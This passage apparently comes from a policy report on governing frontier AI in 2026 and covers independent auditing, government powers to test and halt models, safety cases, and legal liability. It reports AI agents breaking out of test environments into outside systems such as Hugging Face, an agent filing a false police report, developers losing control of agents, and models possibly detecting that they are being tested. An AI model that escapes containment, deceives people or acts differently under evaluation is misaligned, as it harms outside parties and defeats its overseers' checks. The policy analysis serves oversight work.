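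Financial auditors also publish a short opinion and keep most of their evidence confidential. Readers can place some trust in the opinion because a public regulator may inspect the auditor's files. No comparable body inspects METR's files. To address this, the company could redact the public version while a regulator receives the full text and can overrule excessive redactions. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

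Preparing for an audit can reveal problems before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth breach, which its first search had missed, while assembling transcripts to give to METR.

### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment, though the company supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But Anthropic chose METR, decides how much it can see, and can end the arrangement.

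In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

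Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its two most critical reviews. Those reviews are good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, so Gyges's unqualified "no" goes too far. The point about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove them.

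Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. One evaluator it has chosen is the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help corporate customers adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial reason to care about Anthropic's reputation. A strict independence rule would probably exclude Accenture's assessors, even if they do excellent work.

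An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Under the ordinary rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

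Judging whether a model is aligned is much harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor has even more room to be lenient. The companies in the White House Accord have promised to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and each will choose its own.

### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Publicly traded American companies have needed independent auditors since the 1930s, but until 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, so it risked losing both sources of income if its auditors challenged Enron's accounts.

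Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. The big accounting firms were supposed to check the quality of each other's work, and around the same time Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Andersen, a favourable review.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following July. It made several changes to the relationship between companies and auditors:

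- a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor;
- the auditor can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting;
- the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years;
- an auditor can't take on a client whose top finance executives worked on its audit at the same firm in the previous year;
- a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

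Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. For years some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States, so researchers could compare inspected firms with uninspected ones. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

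The reforms did not make every audit reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they chose many of those audits because they were riskier. The audited company also still pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues see this as a problem for AI too, and want the field to find other ways to pay auditors before it grows much larger. They would require outside funding from level 3 upwards. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

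The accord requires an independent board committee similar to the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires, but nobody outside the companies will inspect the auditors' work. In this respect, AI auditing at the end of 2026 looks a lot like financial auditing before Enron.

### The shortage of qualified auditors

A rough calculation suggests that the number of people needed is modest. METR's research assessment took about 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks. If the accord's six companies each needed that much work once a year for each of the four risk categories, the total would be:

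6 × 4 × 27.5 = 660 person-weeks

About 15 full-time auditors could do that. Proper level 2 audits would need more, perhaps several times as many, but still far fewer than a large accounting firm employs.

Qualified auditors are scarce, however. An auditor needs to understand how frontier models work, how tests go wrong, and how to break into a computer network, and someone on the team may need to know about biological weapons. Most people with these skills can earn much more at the companies they would be auditing. Many already own shares in one of these companies and can't easily sell them, because several have not been publicly traded. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from owning such shares directly and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could advise on narrow technical questions.

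Standard independence rules may also be hard to apply. In finance, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. An audit firm whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, such as smaller AI companies, to stay below either limit.

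Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff quickly and subcontract the technical work to specialists. But the specialists would have to be able to change the audit's conclusion, or the audit would be just a checklist with a well-known firm's name on it. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and that its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

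### What the law could require

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have examined the developer's internal controls and checked whether it was meeting its duties under the bill, including a duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The developer would have had to publish a redacted report and show the full one to the attorney general on request. A state agency would have issued binding rules to keep the audits independent, but the developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor.

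Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to stop SB 1047 and called the risks "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, so it might miss dangerous smaller ones and give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no audit requirement.

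Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that California could have used SB 1047 to start setting up mandatory audits and to require companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. An audit might have helped, but a yearly one could easily have missed the breaches. An auditor visiting OpenAI in February, for example, would have had to spot the insecure test network months before staff first saw a model reach the internet.

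The EU's Code of Practice is narrower. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, alongside their own tests, but the evaluators do not audit the whole company. Signatories can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find anyone suitable after searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. If they find no one, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to help train more of them. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which takes the choice of assessor away from the developer.

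California legislators have tried to regulate the auditors themselves. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers could then use the certificate to help defend themselves in court. Registration alone would identify auditors to customers without showing whether they are any good. Certification would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In August 2026, before the legislative session ended, OpenAI endorsed two California bills on safety assessments and auditors. It is unclear whether either became law.

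One law could combine the most useful parts of these proposals. It could require yearly audits of large developers, have a regulator assign auditors from an approved list, and pay the auditors from a fee on the industry. The regulator would receive the unredacted report. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its AI office, so such a fee would not be a big change.

### Whether audits give false comfort

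Newsom's worry about false security also applies to audits. Nobody has agreed on how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable, so an auditor who declares a company "safe" is partly giving a personal opinion. Customers and legislators may then relax. Investors in Wirecard, a German payments company, relied for years on favourable opinions from its auditor, EY, before €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out to be missing in 2020. The public tends to think an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference accountants call the "expectations gap".

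In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low but doubted whether Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk. A simple pass would have left out those doubts, which is a good argument against pass-or-fail audits. Brundage and colleagues would require each audit report to state its assurance level, what it left out and any reservations. The report's conclusions would lapse when the company made an important change to the model or its safeguards. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, much as an accountant qualifies an opinion when a client withholds records.

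The argument is weaker against audits of plain facts. An auditor doesn't need an agreed level of acceptable risk to check whether a monitor covers every training run, whether staff respond to alerts as quickly as the company promised, or whether a test environment is sealed. In all four of Anthropic's known breaches, the model had been told it had no internet access, but Anthropic found that a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An auditor might have discovered this by trying to load a web page. The accord's auditors could begin with checks like these in January 2027, long before anyone agrees on a standard for alignment.

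## Government review before release and the power to stop a model

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it to the company's board, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Governments can take over part of that decision through four powers that people often confuse. A city has the same four powers over builders. It can require them to file plans, inspect the site, refuse a permit, and order work to stop.

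For a frontier model, the powers are:

- being told, when a developer must inform officials about a model and its risks;
- testing, when officials or people they choose examine the model themselves;
- approving, when a developer may not release or use the model until officials agree;
- halting, when officials can order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model, or to withdraw it.

Reviewing, approving and halting models are separate powers, and a government can have one without the others. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has evaluated models for years without the power to delay a release. If officials do nothing, a model that needs approval stays off the market, while one that they can only halt stays on sale. This difference is important for frontier AI because test results are often inconclusive.

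### The voluntary American framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government test some models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

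Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. Public release could be weeks later, although news reports often describe the 30 days as coming just before it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give officials three days and still meet the terms. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

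The order gives nobody the power to block a model. It says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as a prohibition on mandatory licensing, but the wording only stops officials from using that section to require a licence, and leaves Congress free to create one. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision about a model.

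Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House planned to discuss it with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

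By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. Smaller developers can't easily prepare for a review when only their larger rivals have read the rules.

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model on them and a criminal could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to basic facts such as which companies should submit a model, how long a review takes, and what officials may do with the results.

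In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asked which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute regularly tests American models.

A voluntary review can work like a licence in practice. The government that asks for access also buys AI and can investigate the companies that sell it, so a developer might reasonably decide that refusing is too risky. But while the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell how often developers have used it, or whether officials have ever asked a developer to delay a release.

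### The EU's power to test and restrict models

The EU doesn't require approval either. A developer must notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and must also send a safety report if it has signed the Code of Practice. It can then release the model without waiting for an answer. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to test and restrict models.

The AI Office normally starts by asking the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel. It can demand access through the interface that customers use, or deeper access that includes source code.

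If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may offer commitments before this happens, and the Commission can make them binding.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may "request" these measures and can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its yearly revenue, but it cannot switch off the model itself. The developer usually has about two months to challenge a decision in the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

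The Commission has used little of this power so far. Stanciuc reported that it was still reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions more than four months after the summer's breaches became public.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have already proposed going further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have kept an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

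By December 2026 three proposals had replaced it as the main candidates. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft in only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The original bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers that spend more on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). This spending test would be harder to escape than the revenue test in California's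 SB 53, under which a well-funded start-up that has not yet sold anything could avoid the heavier duties.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the original bill's requirements. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. A regulator that can block a model without a binding standard has a lot of discretion, so developers will find its decisions harder to predict.

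Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing here too. Because the licence applies at release, a developer would apparently not need one for a research model it never planned to sell, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

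The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources that go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft also has a liability clause for harm that models do to outsiders.

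| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The federal government, through a new Commerce regulator | The federal government, through a new Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who does the testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | No general licence | Required | Model must meet federal standards |
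| Internal use | Not the main focus | Not covered by the licence | Tested beforehand |
| Status in early December 2026 | Original introduced in July, since revised | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes "due process" for developers and emergency powers for serious and immediate danger. Unless a bill sets up its own procedure, a developer could appeal under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Judges would mostly ask whether the regulator had considered the evidence and explained its decision, and would be reluctant to decide for themselves whether a model was safe. If a court suspended an order to halt a model, the developer could put the model back on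 sale at once. A developer that won an appeal over a refused licence would usually have to wait for the regulator to decide again.

None of the three is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help, but the president can veto a bill, and in September he rejected "guardrails" on AI. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, the draft would delay everything except the emergency powers and a few other measures by 18 months, until September 2028.

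Other proposals deal only with stopping a model, or include it in a broader package. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. The ability to slow a model is useful because officials may hesitate to shut off one that hospitals and banks depend on, but they could order the developer to disable its hacking tools and leave the rest running.

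In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

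### What a safety case would look like

A safety case is a better basis for approving a model than a list of test scores. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence shows that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Test scores alone would not be enough for officials to judge a model, because nobody has agreed on a pass mark.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the safety case and can't run the platform until the regulator accepts it.

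Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at hacking. Its safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

> Claim: releasing this model to the public will not let amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks.
>
> 1. Without safeguards, the model could help an amateur attack a hospital. Our own tests show this, so the case depends on the safeguards.
> 2. Refusal training and filters stop almost everyone who tries. We hired 100 people to get around them, and 98 failed.
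> 3. Monitoring catches most of the rest before they finish an attack. We let 50 mock attackers past the filters, and the monitoring caught 47. **(Weakest step)**
> 4. Nobody can run the model without these safeguards, because the weights are secure. An outside team spent three months trying to steal them and failed.
> 5. If we discover a new weakness, we can restrict the model within an hour. We have done this in two drills.

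On these figures, 2% of attackers get past the filters and the monitoring misses 6% of those:

0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012

That is 12 successful attackers out of 10,000. But the company tested its monitoring on people it had let through. Real attackers who beat the filters will be more skilled than average, and probably better at hiding from the monitoring too. If the monitoring missed half of them, the result would be:

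0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

Now 100 of the 10,000 succeed, about eight times as many, even though every number in the safety case was true. An official who noticed this could ask the company to repeat the third step with people who had beaten the filters themselves. Meanwhile, she could approve a limited release to customers whose identities the company had checked.

This shows the main advantage of a safety case, which is that an official can look for the weak step without repeating every test. The main danger is that the company starts from the conclusion and collects evidence to support it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated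 the work as paperwork. To guard against this, the regulator has to pay someone to argue against the company's case.

### How approval works for drugs and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls a new drug at two points. A company must first send the FDA its plan for testing the drug on people and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. The trials often take six or seven years. The company then applies to sell the drug, and the FDA aims to decide within about a year, or eight months for urgently needed drugs. It can move much faster in an emergency, as in 2020, when it authorised Pfizer's Covid vaccine three weeks after the company applied.

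The FDA gained its powers over drug trials because of the thalidomide disaster. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official in charge of the application, kept finding the evidence incomplete and was still asking for more in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

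Kelsey prevented a much larger disaster in the United States, but some American children were harmed because the company had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely controlled trials. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and gave the FDA more control over trials. The breaches of 2026 also happened during testing, so a law that copied only the FDA's final approval would leave out the control over trials, which is the part most relevant to those breaches.

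Aircraft regulation shows that approval can fail and that the power to halt flights can still prevent harm afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and relies heavily on the manufacturer's employees to check the design on its behalf. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a new automatic system that could push the nose down. After the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded it before the FAA did. The FAA then kept it grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, which prevented further crashes.

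Frontier models differ from both in ways that make approval harder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after making GPT-5.6 Sol generally available. At that pace, the company would have five newer models ready before a ten-month review ended. Developers also keep changing a model and its safeguards, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. And unlike a drug, a model might detect that it is being tested.

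Withdrawing an AI model is also less reliable than grounding an aircraft or recalling a drug. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model.

### The argument for requiring approval

The case for making developers seek approval rests on five premises:

1. A frontier model could cause harm so severe that fines and lawsuits could not make up for it.
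2. Competition gives developers a reason to release models before they have dealt with the risk.
3. Officials can judge models well enough to improve on the developers' own decisions.
4. Holding back a model would prevent much of the harm.
5. The harm prevented is worth more than the delay and the risk of abuse.

No model has yet caused a catastrophe, so the claim about severe harm rests on tests and expert judgment. Still, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The claim about competition is well supported. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause, and some have cited their rivals' behaviour as the reason.

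It is much less clear that officials can judge models well. Developers know their models better than any outsider, pay higher salaries and own most of the computing power. An official can find a flaw in a safety case without knowing more than the developer, but she must understand the case and have time to check it. The US government is currently badly placed to do this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the government's testing centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

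The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about another proposed testing requirement, which it expects to be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. An understaffed office would either approve models it had barely examined or keep developers waiting. The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two bills, provided that Congress pays for the staff.

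A decision made at release can come too late, even if it is the right one. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during tests. A developer can also use a dangerous model internally for months before asking to sell it, and thieves could steal the weights in that time. Approval for the most capable models would therefore have to start earlier, perhaps with a safety case before the developer tests their hacking abilities. The FDA's 30-day wait before a drug trial is a good precedent, because it gives officials a chance to object but lets the work go ahead if they don't.

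Open release both strengthens and weakens the case for requiring government approval. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government can stop them from spreading only before release. But a foreign developer could publish a similar model on a server outside the country, and Americans could download it within minutes. US law could stop companies from selling access to that model or hosting it on American servers, which would reduce its use, but a determined criminal would still get it. An approval requirement in one country therefore only delays the spread of such models, and is most useful when the models it covers are well ahead of anything available elsewhere.

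Delay can also do harm. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and argued that patients had lost far more than they gained. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but patients who go without a useful drug are harmed even if nobody can identify them. Delaying an AI model could have the same effect. Defenders use models with strong hacking abilities to find and fix flaws, so holding one back for six months could leave hospitals exposed for longer. Giving trusted defenders early access, as the June order proposes, would greatly reduce this harm.

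Political misuse is harder to solve, because an administration could use approval to reward friendly companies or punish critics. It could also demand that a model give more flattering answers about the president and delay its licence on a safety pretext. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The report raised concerns about the centre's independence that would be far more serious if the centre could block a release.

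Drug approval shows that political interference can happen even at a respected agency. In 2003 a company applied to sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. The FDA's scientific staff supported wider access, but political appointees delayed it under one president, and the health secretary overruled the agency under the next. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions, calling the secretary's decision politically motivated. The courts eventually corrected the abuse, but this took ten years, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then.

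These objections apply most strongly to a licence for every frontier model, and less to a narrow rule that requires approval only when a model crosses a published capability threshold or the developer can't rule out that it has. Few models would need review, so a small staff could examine each one properly. The law could give the regulator 30 days to object, require written reasons for any refusal, and require a court to review the refusal within weeks. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, though the regulator could still halt it later. That power would be useless once a model's weights were published, so a developer planning to publish weights should have to wait for an answer.

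## Liability, insurance and safe harbours

Officials who approve a model have to judge its safety in advance, whereas liability lets a developer decide how careful to be and makes it pay if it harms someone. A shopkeeper mops up spills because a customer who slips can sue, and nobody has to tell him how. A developer that expects to pay for break-ins by its models has a similar reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them, and it knows much more than a legislator does about how to do that.

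Liability works only if victims can win their cases and developers can pay, and neither is certain for frontier AI.

### What a breached company would have to prove

Suppose a frontier developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into an online pharmacy's servers. The pharmacy spends $2 million investigating the breach and rebuilding its systems, and loses $3 million in sales while its website is down. The pharmacy would probably sue the developer for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

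The pharmacy would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, which depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. After the summer of 2026, no developer could plausibly say it had never imagined a hacking test reaching an outsider. The California Attorney General calls even the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

The pharmacy would also have to show that the developer was careless. In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge who had earlier decided the tugboat case, suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution for which:

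B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose isolating the test computers would have cost $100,000, and the pharmacy's $5 million loss had a 5% chance of happening without it. The expected harm was 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000, more than the cost of isolation, so the developer should have isolated them. If the chance was 1%, the expected harm was $50,000, and the developer would not be negligent under the formula.

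Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows the true probability for a new model, so juries need more concrete evidence. The developer's published safety framework could be part of that evidence. If the developer promised live monitoring of every test and nobody was watching this one, the pharmacy could argue that the developer itself considered monitoring reasonable. California similarly alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Courts usually treat a company's rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as the legal standard. If the rules did set the standard, a company could protect itself by writing weaker ones.

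What other developers do matters too. If most of them ran such tests on computers with no internet connection, a developer that did not would look careless. Boone reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a negligence case, a developer could use that argument to suggest that even competent developers struggle to contain their models, but a plaintiff could use it to suggest that they all knew about the problem.

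The pharmacy must then prove causation, which means showing that the break-in would not have happened without the developer's carelessness and that the harm was not too remote from that carelessness. The developer might reply that the pharmacy had left a known flaw unfixed for a year. In California, a jury that found the pharmacy 20% at fault would reduce its damages from $5 million to $4 million.

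Under a California law in force since January 2026, no one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend themselves by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A developer can still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The biggest obstacle may be the kind of loss the pharmacy suffered. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when a claimant has lost only money, without injury or damage to property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for the income they lost when residents moved out. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover it. The pharmacy would have to persuade a court that altered data or disabled servers count as damaged property.

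California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer recover the cost of investigating the damage, but only if the defendant accessed the computer knowingly. The pharmacy could therefore lose under this law because it can't prove the defendant's knowledge, and the other law might not cover most of its losses.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant still has to prove causation and loss. Courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful.

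A court might treat testing a model with strong hacking abilities and weakened safeguards in the same way. The developer would answer that the test is quite safe on a properly sealed computer, so ordinary negligence rules should apply. Courts have been slow to extend strict liability to new activities, and the pharmacy should not count on a court doing so here.

Strict liability would make developers pay for testing accidents even when they had taken reasonable care, so they would have to consider whether each risky test is worth running at all. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for such accidents, however many risky tests it runs. Strict liability could therefore discourage useful safety tests, unless developers are also strictly liable for harm after release and so still gain by discovering dangers early.

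Companies can also be strictly liable for defective products. Florida alleges both strict liability and negligence in its suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Strict liability would be much less useful to the pharmacy if the agent ran on a research model that the developer had never sold.

### The lawsuits over the 2026 breaches

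Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September, has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence, it cites OpenAI's decision to disable the agents' cyber safeguards and give them tasks they could not solve as intended.

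LASST did not own the hacked computers, so it sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets a private party challenge unlawful business practices if it has lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the breach. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association. The law doesn't provide for damages, and LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access again.

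California's own suit goes further by seeking any profits OpenAI made from its risky practices. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of those episodes came before July, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected a breach.

The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as clean air or an open road. The state doesn't need a victim who is willing to sue. California cities and counties used the same theory against companies that had sold lead paint, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers in 2021, warning against stretching the idea to cover any product that causes social harm.

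The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A lawsuit may produce more, because each side can ask the judge to make the other hand over evidence. That evidence could reveal what OpenAI's managers knew in May, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists several incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

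A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

None of the three California suits seeks compensation for an organisation whose systems a model broke into. The suits may change how developers run tests, but they won't establish how much a developer owes a company like the pharmacy.

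### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. Take a developer worth $100 billion whose next model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

Expected harm: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Expected payment: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million, at most

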